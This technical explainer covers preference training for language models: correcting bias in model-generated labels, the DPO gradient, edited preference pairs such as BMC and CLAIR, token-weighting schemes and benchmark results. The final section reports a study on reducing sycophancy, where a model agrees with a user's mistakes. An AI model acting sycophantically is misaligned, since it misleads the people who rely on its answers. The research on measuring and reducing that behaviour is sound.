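The panel's error rate on Chatbot Arena was 34.3 percent overall and 19.5 percent in the lower-risk half, which implies about 49 percent in the higher-risk half, no better than a coin flip. If people labelled the higher-risk half and always matched the reference votes, the overall error rate would fall to about 10 percent. If they labelled a random half instead, it would fall to about 17 percent. The actual reductions would be smaller, because the reference votes come from individual users with whom other people often disagree.

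A simpler score, the uncertainty in the panel's average probability, would leave about 11 percent under the same assumptions, so most of the benefit is available without the full method. Both scores can miss errors that the panel members share, and Ba and colleagues warn against treating a low risk as a guarantee of correctness.

Routing can also make a bias correction wrong. Suppose the annotator model in the length example overstates the preference for long responses by 20 points on difficult pairs and by 6 on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. The average bias is still 13 points. If people label only the difficult pairs, the developer will subtract 20 points from 68 and conclude that people prefer the longer response 48 percent of the time, when the true figure is 55. Most correction methods assume that the choice of items does not depend on earlier preferences, according to *Prediction-Powered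 LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, although some newer ones allow for such dependence. A simple safeguard is to have people label a separate random sample and estimate the bias only from that.

### Where correction fails

A correction moves the model's labels towards the human labels, whether or not the human labels are good. If an annotator model had favoured open explanations over the evasive replies that Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded, debiased DPO would have removed that preference as a bias. Random errors in the human labels do less damage. If a fifth of the human labels in the length example were chosen at random, the corrected figure would move from 55 to 54 percent on average.

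Careless annotators are still hard to identify, because an annotator who disagrees with the expert checking the work may be honest but have different preferences. Liu and colleagues, who studied human annotators, therefore propose checking self-consistency instead of agreement with an expert. This can expose people who label at random, but an annotator who always favours long answers would pass.

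A human sample that is large enough overall can still be too small for a particular kind of prompt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that evaluation can become biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy varies across the data, and its method can estimate error rates separately for different groups of outputs. If a model overstates the preference for length by 26 points in chat and not at all in coding, subtracting the average of 13 points from both makes both figures wrong. Debiased DPO can learn such differences because it works on individual pairs, but it needs human labels for each kind of prompt. Dividing 500 labels among ten kinds of prompt leaves 50 for each, and at 25 percent disagreement the standard error of each bias estimate is about 7 points.

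A shift in the responses is a different problem, which the weights in debiased DPO are meant to correct. The main DPO experiments did not test these weights, because the human-labelled pairs were a random subset of the same data. In practice, the weights can be extreme for long responses. If each token of a 200-token response is 5 percent more probable under one model than under another, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000, and a single pair can dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues limit the weights to a fixed range in their IPO variant, which keeps training stable but can bring back some of the bias.

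Weighting does not help with features that are missing from the human sample. If people labelled only plain-text responses, a developer cannot use their labels to measure how strongly the annotator model favours markdown. If the model being trained begins to use markdown, the developer would need new human labels to measure that preference.

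## The case for correlated preference pairs

Better labels do not change the responses, and two responses written separately usually differ in length, wording and structure as well as in quality. Jiang and colleagues propose BMC (bridging and modeling correlations), a method that uses correlated pairs, in which the responses should differ only where quality differs. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a similar method, CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In both methods, a language model called the reviser edits responses to create the pairs.

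D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call ordinary preference pairs underspecified, because the label does not identify which difference mattered and an objective such as DPO "will exploit any difference" to lower the loss. If a reviser had changed only the name in the rejected response of the South African pair, the two responses would have differed only in having "Cyril Ramaphosa" or "Jacob Zuma", and the model could have learned only about the name.

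That edit would also have removed the original chosen response's advice to check a recent source, which the annotator may have valued. In these methods, the reviser has to decide which differences count as quality.

The case for correlated pairs is strongest when incidental differences between the responses, such as length, usually favour one side. Differences that favour neither side consistently cancel out over many pairs, so removing them reduces the amount of data needed but does not remove a bias.

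Jiang and colleagues add that an edited response lies between the two originals, so the trained model has less far to move. This suits the common aim of changing a model's overall behaviour as little as possible during preference training. They also suggest that unrelated responses give less informative gradients. Since they found that gradients grew as the responses in a pair became less alike, this must mean that less of the gradient concerns quality, not that the gradients are smaller.

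### What the DPO gradient compares

DPO lowers its loss on a pair by moving the trained model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin $\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The reference model affects only the factor in front of the bracket, which is the same for the whole pair. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the bracket equals

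$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,\,y_{w,<t})\;-\;\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})$$

If both responses open with the same tokens, each of those tokens follows the same context in both, so the opening terms of the two sums are identical and cancel exactly. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that the network's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts each token, are also the same until the responses differ.

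An invented pair shows what happens after that point. The prompt is a question about how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk, and each word counts as one token for simplicity.

| Words | Chosen response | Rejected response | What remains in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Boil it for | Boil it for | Nothing |
| 4 | ten | two | The full contrast between "ten" and "two" |
| 5 to 10 | minutes, then cool it in water | minutes, then cool it in water | Only the effect of the different contexts |

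At the fourth word, both responses still have the same context. The network gives every possible next word a raw score $z$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The sum is the same for both words, so it drops out of the difference:

$$\log p(\text{ten}) - \log p(\text{two}) = z_{\text{ten}} - z_{\text{two}}$$

The gradient therefore raises the logit of "ten", lowers the logit of "two" by the same amount and leaves all other logits unchanged. Its size doesn't depend on the probabilities of the two words.

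From the fifth word on, the two responses have the same words in different contexts. Suppose two numbers summarize the hidden state before "minutes", (3, 1) after "ten" and (3, 0) after "two", and the model gives "minutes" a probability of 0.9 in both cases. For the weights in the last layer that score "minutes", the gradient of its log-probability is the hidden state multiplied by $1-0.9$. That gives (0.3, 0.1) for the chosen response and (0.3, 0) for the rejected one, a difference of (0, 0.1). The large common part cancels. The remainder trains the model to give "minutes" a slightly higher probability after "ten" than after "two", which does little harm but is unrelated to eggs.

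Many such remainders can add up. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) study models that extract information from text into a fixed format full of brackets and field names. A correct output and an incorrect one may differ in only one label. *TAB-PO* argues that much of DPO's update then goes to the shared formatting, an effect it calls gradient dilution. By the derivation above, only formatting after the first difference can contribute remainders, so their total is smaller when an error comes near the end of a response than when the same error comes near the beginning.

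Now suppose that another model had written the chosen response separately: "Great question! For a firm yolk, boil your egg for about ten minutes." Nothing cancels exactly, because the responses differ from the first word. Any pair contrasts two different words in the same context only once, at the first position where the responses differ. In the edited pair, those words are "ten" and "two". In the separately written pair, they are "Great" and "Boil", so the pair most directly teaches the model how to open a reply. The update also favours "ten minutes", but it favours every other word in the chosen response too.

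### BMC: editing the rejected response with a reference

BMC begins with an existing preference pair. The reviser receives the prompt and both responses, and edits the rejected response using the chosen one as a guide. The edited text becomes the new chosen response, the rejected response stays the same, and the original chosen response is not used in training.

For the egg prompt, the reviser would see the reply that begins "Great question!" and the reply that recommends two minutes. It should change only the time in the second reply, using the correct time from the first, which gives "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in water." The result has no greeting because the second reply had none.

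Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the reviser, with two prompts. For question answering and mathematics, they gave it a problem, the correct answer and the trained model's attempt. They told it to correct the attempt by changing as few words as possible, or to reply only "None" if the attempt was already good enough. In these tasks the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one was the model's attempt, which could easily be right. They dropped the pairs marked "None", which made up 31 percent of the question-answering pairs and 43 percent of the mathematics pairs. GPT-4 therefore also served as an annotator, since its replies determined which attempts counted as wrong.

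The other prompt is for general instructions, with pairs from UltraFeedback. The reviser is told that people prefer Response 1 to Response 2, and has to make the smallest changes that improve Response 2 while keeping as much of its correct content as possible. It has no option to leave the response unchanged. The claim about people is inaccurate, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings.

At the prices of the time, Jiang and colleagues estimated the cost at about 0.3 cents per pair for question answering and 1.4 cents for general instructions, where responses are longer. Each pair needs one query, without repeated sampling or comparison in both orders.

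The reference gives the reviser the correct answer to work from. Without one, the reviser might change "two" to "five", and the pair would train the model to make a different mistake. Jiang and colleagues found that leaving the reference out lowered scores on all three kinds of task. But using a reference also makes the method depend on the original label being right. If an annotator had preferred a reply recommending two minutes to one recommending ten, the reviser would be instructed to improve the correct reply by consulting the wrong one. A capable reviser might not copy the error, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the label could be wrong.

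Instructions to make small changes also have a limited effect. Jiang and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by edit distance, which is 0 for identical texts. In the group with the most similar responses, the average distance was 0.57 before editing and 0.45 after. These edited pairs still contain many more differences than the egg example.

### CLAIR: improving the trained model's own answer

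CLAIR creates its own preference pairs instead of starting from existing ones. The model being trained answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves it without seeing a reference answer, and the revision becomes the chosen response. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4 Turbo to revise its answers.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' prompt tells the reviser to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The reviser reasons step by step before it writes, copies the parts that need no correction, and does not hint that the text is a revision. They discarded outputs in the wrong format and revisions that changed the length too much, which they say happened mainly when the reviser misunderstood the task. About 29,000 pairs remained from 32,000 prompts.

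D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also consider preference pairs underspecified because a label does not show whether the chosen response is good enough to imitate. If chosen responses typically deserve 8 out of 10 and rejected ones 6, a model whose own answers deserve 9 may get worse by learning from them. The researchers estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80 percent of UltraFeedback's chosen responses. CLAIR addresses this problem because its chosen response is meant to be better than what the model being trained just wrote, so raising that response's probability should help. The researchers also designed anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of training objectives that control whether each response's probability rises or falls, whereas DPO controls only the gap between them.

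One of their published examples shows both the appeal of the method and how loosely a reviser can follow its instructions. A user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two in one place and three in another. The revision gives three both times, which is the kind of correction that the argument for correlated pairs requires. But it also adds a percentage, praises Paris as a culinary capital and drops Llama's closing question. The two texts are identical for only the first 15 words. Llama's answer then has "we can use" where the revision has "let's consider", so the only difference that follows identical text is one of wording. The request for an engaging answer may encourage changes like these, and BMC's prompts contain no request for them.

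D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also measured how much the two responses overlap in four kinds of pair made for the same prompts. The table gives the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses, and the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one response into the other.

| How the pair was made | Shared tokens | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 |
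| Two answers from Llama, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 39% | 1,258 |
| Two UltraFeedback responses, already judged | 18% | 1,203 |
| Llama's answer and a separate answer from GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 1,607 |

The wide margin claimed for CLAIR holds for shared tokens when its pairs are compared with pairs from two different models. Compared with two answers from Llama, CLAIR's pairs share only four points more of their tokens and differ by 12 percent fewer edits. A developer can apparently get much of the overlap by sampling twice from one model. But the difference between those two answers would be accidental, while a revision is at least meant to make the preferred answer better.

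### The reverse route: degrading the chosen response

A developer can also create a preference pair by damaging a good response, then using the original as the chosen response and the damaged copy as the rejected one.

| | BMC | CLAIR | Reverse route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to edit | Rejected response of an existing pair | Trained model's own answer | A good response |
| Reference for the editor | Original chosen response | None | Optionally, a real bad response |
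| Role of the edited text | Chosen | Chosen | Rejected |
| Typical failure | The edit copies a wrong label | The edit introduces a new error | The damage looks unlike real mistakes |

With the reverse route, the model can learn to produce a response that somebody has already checked, whereas BMC and CLAIR train it towards new text from the reviser. Jiang and colleagues do not discuss this advantage.

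Jiang and colleagues tried degrading the chosen response, with and without the original rejected response as a reference, and this did somewhat worse than BMC. They suggest that language models, because they are trained to write well, are poor at imitating the subtle errors of a weaker model. They used a model that scores similarity in meaning to compare each edited response with the original it was meant to resemble. Improved responses scored 0.88 against the original chosen responses, while degraded ones scored 0.73 against the original rejected responses. This fits their explanation, but the same gap would appear if the editing model made fewer changes when asked to degrade a response.

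Fodeh and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing errors from a record of the model's own mistakes. They run their fine-tuned model on held-out data, count how often it mistakes each label for each other label, and use the counts to decide which error to insert in a correct output. If the model had mistaken "method" for "task" 30 times and for "tool" 10 times, a damaged copy would replace "method" with "task" about three times in four. Other copies omit a record, add a false one or break a link between records. Experts supplied 40 percent of the pairs, based on ambiguities they had met while annotating. The approach works because the outputs have a fixed structure and a known set of labels, but there is no comparable list of the ways a chatbot's reply can be slightly unhelpful.

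The two responses in a pair can also share an opening and differ after it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, describe an earlier method, Step-DPO, that finds the first wrong step in a mathematical solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation from there. The earlier steps cancel, but a person or a model has to locate the error. Jiang and colleagues tested a cruder version, in which the trained model continues the beginning of the chosen response and its continuation becomes the rejected response. This did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. The opening cancels perfectly, but the continuations differ in as many incidental ways as two separate responses do. Shared text is therefore useful only if the remaining differences are the relevant ones.

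### Giving more weight to the words that differ

The second half of BMC changes the training loss. DPO adds up the changes in log-probability of all the tokens in a response with equal weight, and Jiang and colleagues argue that a few decisive words can then get lost. They first align the two responses by edit distance to find the words that differ, ignoring very common ones such as "the". A differing token to which the trained model gives probability $p$ then gets the weight

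$$\lambda = 1 + \min\!\Big(\frac{1}{p},\;\delta\Big)$$

and every other token gets a weight of 1. The cap $\delta$ stops very improbable tokens from dominating. The weights change during training as $p$ changes, but the gradient calculation treats them as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss by manipulating them.

| Probability of the differing token | Weight with $\delta = 3$ | Weight with $\delta = 2$ |
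|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3 |

In the egg pair, suppose the reference model gives "ten" a probability of 0.4 and "two" a probability of 0.2, and training has so far moved these to 0.5 and 0.1. The log-probability of "ten" has risen by 0.22 and that of "two" has fallen by 0.69, so together they contribute 0.92 to the difference between the responses under ordinary DPO. With $\delta = 3$, "ten" gets a weight of 3 and "two" a weight of 4, which raises the contribution to $3 \times 0.22 + 4 \times 0.69 \approx 3.44$. At $\beta = 0.05$, which Jiang and colleagues used for question answering, the margin from these two words rises from 0.05 to 0.17. Their contrast now counts for three to four times as much relative to the later shared words, whose small remaining contributions do not change.

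The formula changes the weights mainly by emphasizing differing tokens at all, and less by adjusting to the model's confidence. A differing token always gets at least twice the weight of a shared one, even if the model is certain of it. Jiang and colleagues used a $\delta$ of 3 for question answering, 2.5 for mathematics and 2 for general instructions. With a $\delta$ of 2, all weights for differing tokens lie between 2 and 3, and every differing token with a probability below one half gets the same weight.

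The weighting also depends on the reviser changing only what matters. In the restaurant example, it would emphasize the remark about culinary capitals as well as the corrected count. It might even emphasize the remark more, because the remark would probably be harder for the model to predict.

### Testing the rule for rejected tokens

In the chosen response, the formula gives more emphasis to words with a low probability because the model has not yet learned them. Jiang and colleagues use the same formula for the rejected response, although we might expect the opposite rule there, since a wrong word with a high probability is a mistake that the model is likely to make.

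Jiang and colleagues conclude that a confident later token in a mistake deserves a smaller penalty, because wrong tokens tend to occur in a row and the later ones follow from the first. Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1904 Olympics. The edited response names St. Louis, and the rejected one names New York. The error is "New", to which the model might give a probability of 0.1. After "New", "York" is the natural next word, with a probability of perhaps 0.95, so penalizing it would train the model against a good continuation. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The first token of a differing stretch in the rejected response had a low average probability, and the later ones had much higher probabilities.

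The example supports the reasoning, but the formula only partly follows it. BMC penalizes "York" less than "New", with weights of 2.05 and 4. But ordinary DPO would give "York" a weight of 1, so BMC roughly doubles the penalty on a word it is meant to spare.

Ordinary DPO already produces smaller gradients for predictable words. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the absolute values of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits sum to $2(1-p)$. Taken separately, "New" gets 1.8 and "York" gets 0.1, a ratio of 18 to 1. BMC's weights raise the ratio to about 35 to 1. Weighting the tokens equally in the sum therefore didn't give them equal influence, and the problem BMC's rule addresses was smaller than the uniform sum suggests.

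A more serious problem is that an improbable word is not necessarily an error. When a sentence takes a new direction, the word that begins it is usually hard to predict and the words after it are easier, whether or not the new direction is right. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found probably reflects how language models predict text more than where mistakes occur.

The rule also gives its lowest weights to errors of which the model is confident. Suppose it gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "ten" only 0.05. The weights are then 2.11 for "two" and 4 for "ten", so the formula penalizes the wrong answer less just when the model is most attached to it. At the first difference this turns out to matter little. Both words compete in the same context, and raising "ten" takes probability mainly from "two", which has most of it. For a chosen weight $\lambda_w$ and a rejected weight $\lambda_l$,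 the downward push on the logit of "two" is

$$\lambda_w\,p(\text{two}) + \lambda_l\,\big(1-p(\text{two})\big) = 4 \times 0.9 + 2.11 \times 0.1 \approx 3.8$$

compared with 1 under ordinary DPO. The objection keeps its force for confident errors later in the response, where no chosen word competes in the same context and the weight on the rejected word has to do the work.

You also can't tell from a token's probability what else will change if training suppresses it, because all tokens share the same parameters. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) gives the effect of one small update on a single token. If $\phi_i$ is the gradient of that token's log-probability and $g$ is the gradient of the margin between the two responses, the change in the token's log-probability is proportional to the inner product $\phi_i^{\top} g$. The log-probability rises when the two gradients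 point in broadly similar directions and falls when they point in broadly opposite ones. A word in the chosen response can therefore lose probability even though the margin grows, and this danger is greatest when the responses are nearly identical.

Dutulescu and colleagues base their weights on this kind of interaction. For each rejected token, they compare the update that would make it more probable with the update that favours the chosen response, and with the average of such updates over the whole dataset. If it points in nearly the same direction as either, penalizing the token would undo something useful, so they reduce its penalty. By their formula, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas ordinary DPO's are 1 and BMC's are never below 1. The method therefore roughly halves the push against rejected responses as a whole, which alone could explain some of its effect. It did better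 than DPO on average in their tests, which used Olmo 3's preference data rather than edited pairs.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing their rule directly in a run with $\delta = 1$, which gives every differing token a weight of 2 whatever its probability. Question-answering accuracy was lower than with $\delta = 3$ but higher than with ordinary DPO. Setting $\delta = 1$ removed the dependence on confidence for chosen and rejected tokens at once and also lowered their average weight, so the result does not show whether the rule for rejected tokens helps.

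## What experiments with correlated pairs found

In experiments with correlated pairs, a strong reviser such as GPT-4 usually writes the edited responses, and researchers often also change the training loss. An experiment therefore supports using correlated pairs only if it separates the effect of editing from the effects of the reviser's skill and the new loss.

### Questions with known answers

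Jiang and colleagues tested BMC in 2024 on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They fine-tuned one copy on about 15,700 question-answering problems and another on 40,000 mathematics problems, then built preference pairs from the same problems. Both tasks have correct answers, so the scores do not depend on a judge's preferences. For each task, the table gives the average accuracy over four test sets.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics |
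|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary DPO on the original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| Original pairs with BMC's token weights | 62.5 | 48.8 |
| Ordinary DPO on edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 |
| Edited pairs with BMC's token weights | 65.1 | 49.6 |

Editing alone produced 2.1 of the 3.8 points that the full method gained over ordinary DPO in question answering, and 0.8 of the 1.3 points in mathematics. These averages may understate editing's share in question answering, because they count small test sets as heavily as large ones. Most of the benefit from adding the token weights to edited pairs came from OpenBookQA, which has 500 of the 4,307 questions. Accuracy there rose from 56.0 to 60.4, while the other three sets gained a point or less. If every question counts equally, editing adds 2.4 points and the weights add 1.0.

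The mathematics result is less certain. If two models made independent errors, the difference between their averages would typically vary by chance by about 0.8 points in mathematics and 1.2 in question answering. Jiang and colleagues also combined BMC with four other training objectives, and scores improved with all four, by 2.5 to 3.9 points in question answering and by 0.1 to 1.3 in mathematics. Because the question-answering gains were so consistent, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

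The ordinary pairs were also at a disadvantage because their chosen responses were the datasets' own solutions, which the model had already learned from during fine-tuning. The edited responses were new text from GPT-4, so the model may have benefited from seeing new solutions as well as from the closer comparison.

### Which edits helped

Further experiments varied the direction of the edit and what the reviser could see. All of them used BMC's token weights, so the right baseline is training on the original pairs with the same weights.

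| Edit | Other response shown to the reviser | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.5 | 48.8 |
| Improve the rejected response | Yes | 65.1 | 49.6 |
| Improve the rejected response | No | 64.3 | 49.2 |
| Degrade the chosen response | Yes | 64.6 | 48.7 |
| Degrade the chosen response | No | 63.9 | 48.6 |

Every kind of edit helped in question answering. When GPT-4 wrote a degraded version of the chosen response, the chosen response itself was still the dataset's familiar solution, so new solutions cannot explain all of the gain. In mathematics, degrading the chosen response did not help, so the benefit there may have come from GPT-4's corrected solutions rather than from the similarity of the two responses.

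Removing the reference lowered scores by 0.8 points in question answering and 0.4 in mathematics, perhaps because GPT-4 could solve most of the problems unaided. The drop was larger on general instructions, where BMC's win rate fell by 2.6 points.

In the "continue writing" control described earlier, where the two responses share only an opening, accuracy was 60.9 in question answering and 47.8 in mathematics. Both figures are too close to those of ordinary DPO to show that the control did harm. Wrong labels may have lowered these scores, since a model that starts from part of a correct solution is more likely to finish it correctly.

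Developers may not need to edit every pair. When Jiang and colleagues varied the share of edited data, the largest improvement came from the first 20 percent, and performance levelled off beyond 80 percent. They also replaced GPT-4 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reviser, which lowered accuracy only from 65.1 to 64.6 in question answering and from 49.6 to 49.4 in mathematics. An open model can therefore serve as the reviser, although this one was ten times the size of the model being trained.

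Training only on the words that differ between the two responses worked badly. FIGA, an earlier method, raises the probability of the differing words in the edited response, lowers it for those in the rejected response, and ignores all other words. It scored 55.8 in question answering and 44.6 in mathematics, below the model before any preference training. FIGA also uses no reference model, so ignoring the shared words may not be the only reason for its low scores.

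Another result counts against the argument that edited pairs let a model improve with less movement. In the experiments on general instructions, DPO with identical settings moved the model further from the reference model when it used edited pairs. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as more efficient learning, and they found that the token weights made the movement steadier. The learning carried over to unedited text. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the model trained with BMC ranked the chosen response higher 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent after ordinary DPO.

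### Four datasets and a different objective

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed a broader comparison, also in 2024. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from the same year, on the four kinds of pair whose overlap they had measured, all built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Besides the CLAIR pairs, these were:

- on-policy pairs, with two answers from Llama and GPT-4 Turbo as judge ("on-policy" means that the text comes from the model being trained)
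- off-policy pairs, with UltraFeedback's own responses and labels
- "stronger preferred" pairs, in which a separate answer from GPT-4 Turbo was always the chosen response and Llama's the rejected one.

The researchers trained on each dataset with several objectives, including two versions of anchored preference optimization (APO). Write $r_w = \beta\Delta_w$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta_l$ for the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, multiplied by $\beta$. The loss for APO-zero is

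$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

It falls when the chosen response becomes more probable or the rejected one less probable. DPO also pushes the two responses in these directions, but it always gives both pushes the same weight, $\sigma(r_l - r_w)$. APO-zero weights each push separately by

$$\delta(r) = \sigma(r)\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

This weight is 0.25 when a response's probability has not changed, and shrinks as the probability moves away from its starting value.

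Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 40. Then $r_w$ is −1 and $r_l$ is −4. DPO gives a weight of 0.047 both to raising the chosen response's log-probability and to lowering the rejected response's. APO-zero gives 0.197 to the first and only 0.018 to the second. APO-zero therefore mainly restores the chosen response's probability, whereas DPO does little to restore it once the margin is wide.

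APO-down is for pairs whose chosen responses are worse than what the trained model already writes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The first term lowers the probability of the chosen response, and the second widens its lead over the rejected one. Both responses should therefore become less probable, especially the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues expected APO-zero to suit the CLAIR pairs and APO-down to suit the off-policy pairs, whose chosen responses were mostly weaker.

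### CLAIR's gains on MixEval-Hard

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers from 16 benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether each response matches the known answer. Before the new training, Llama scored 41.45 percent on the June 2024 version and 40.5 percent on the August version, which has different questions. The researchers trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass. The table shows the gain in percentage points at the best of these 18 checkpoints.

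| Pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| On-policy | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Off-policy | 1.10 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 4.65 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45 percent of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo. On the June questions, CLAIR seemed to need APO-zero, since training on the same pairs with DPO produced almost no gain. On the August questions, training with DPO produced a gain of 5.05 points, and CLAIR's lead over the on-policy pairs under APO-zero shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6. The choice of questions therefore affected the comparison about as much as the choice of data.

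Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test itself also exaggerates the gains. With 988 questions in the June version, chance can easily shift the difference between two models by 2 points. The averages over all 18 checkpoints are more reliable. CLAIR with APO-zero averaged gains of 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, beating the best results from the other datasets in the main comparison by 1.3 and 0.9 points. CLAIR has an advantage on both versions, but a much smaller one than in the headline result.

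More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 34.3 to 49.2 percent. Accuracy on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 43.7 to 39.0 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have learned that much trivia from 29,000 revisions of general answers, so some of the TriviaQA gain probably came from stating answers in a way that more clearly matched the expected ones.

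On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the on-policy pairs did better, with a best length-controlled gain of 7.6 points compared with 5.1 for CLAIR. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because it has known answers and they could afford to test every checkpoint on it.

The objectives performed broadly as predicted. APO-down worked best on the off-policy pairs, with gains of 2.70 and 4.80 points. On the CLAIR pairs it made the model worse at every checkpoint, as we would expect if the revisions were better than Llama's own answers. On all four datasets, DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and later like APO-down, lowering the probability of both responses. This may explain DPO's poor June result on CLAIR, but not why the same training did well on the August questions.

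### More than imitation of a stronger model

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in the CLAIR pairs, so Llama might have learned just by imitating it. The "stronger preferred" pairs allow a test of this explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote their chosen responses too. Training on these pairs with either DPO or APO-zero made the model worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the same GPT-4 Turbo answers, without the rejected responses, gained 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August. The harm therefore came from contrasting GPT-4 Turbo's answers with Llama's own.

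Supervised fine-tuning on the CLAIR revisions gained only 0.65 and 2.70 points, much less than APO-zero did with the complete pairs, so imitation does not account for CLAIR's result. The researchers also found that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses changed in similar ways on the CLAIR and "stronger preferred" pairs, although the CLAIR pairs improved the model and the others damaged it. A developer could not have detected the damage from these probabilities alone.

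This control does not prove that small revisions are the best way to make close pairs. The on-policy pairs, which overlap almost as much as CLAIR's, gave most of the benefit even though GPT-4 Turbo wrote none of their text. In both CLAIR and the on-policy pairs, the chosen response is close to what Llama would write, and this similarity may matter more than keeping the edit small.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested the comparison itself more directly by also training with an unpaired version of APO-zero, which treats the chosen and rejected responses as separate examples. The loss is the same, but text shared by the two responses cancels within an update only if the update includes both.

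| Pairs | Paired, June | Unpaired, June | Paired, August | Unpaired, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 7.65 | 1.40 | 5.95 | 3.20 |
| On-policy | 4.65 | 4.35 | 5.35 | 5.60 |

Separating the responses removed much of CLAIR's gain and left the on-policy results almost unchanged. This fits the argument that a model learns most from a revision when it is trained on the revision and the original together. Another objective, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), gave the opposite result on the CLAIR pairs. Its unpaired version gained 3.75 points in June and 5.80 in August, compared with 2.15 and 4.65 for the paired version. The benefit of training on both responses together therefore depends on the objective.

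### Smaller edits against sycophancy

Asking the same reviser for smaller or larger changes tests closeness more directly. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user's mistakes. The study used Chinese-language practice conversations for autistic children, in which a therapist should not reinforce a wrong answer. If a child says that apples are blue, a sycophantic reply agrees or offers praise, while a better one stays neutral, repeats the question and perhaps gives a hint.

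GPT-4.1 wrote examples of children's mistakes and evasive answers, and a model trained for this work replied to them. If the reply was sycophantic, it became the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen one. If the reply was good, it became the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 wrote a sycophantic version as the rejected one. An expert in autism intervention removed about 9 percent of the 1,200 pairs as unsuitable, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

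Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. Their method, TD-DPO, finds the words that differ between the two responses and reweights words only in the rejected one. In the best setting, differing words count twice as much as in DPO and shared words count half as much. To test the value of small edits, they built a second dataset without telling the reviser to make minimal changes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both datasets with five objectives, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was sycophantic.

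| Objective | With minimal edits | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.8% | 84.1% |
| SimPO | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| ConfPO | 70.3% | 67.0% |
| OTPO | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 87.9% |

(SimPO, ConfPO and OTPO are variants of DPO that adjust for length or give tokens different weights.)

The minimal-edit instruction helped with all five objectives, but only by two to eight replies out of 182. Any one of these gains could be due to chance. Finding a gain with every objective is some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because all five used the same data and test conversations. The effect is also small compared with the effect of preference training as a whole. The model scored 58.2 percent before preference training, and DPO raised that by about 26 points without the instruction and 29 with it.

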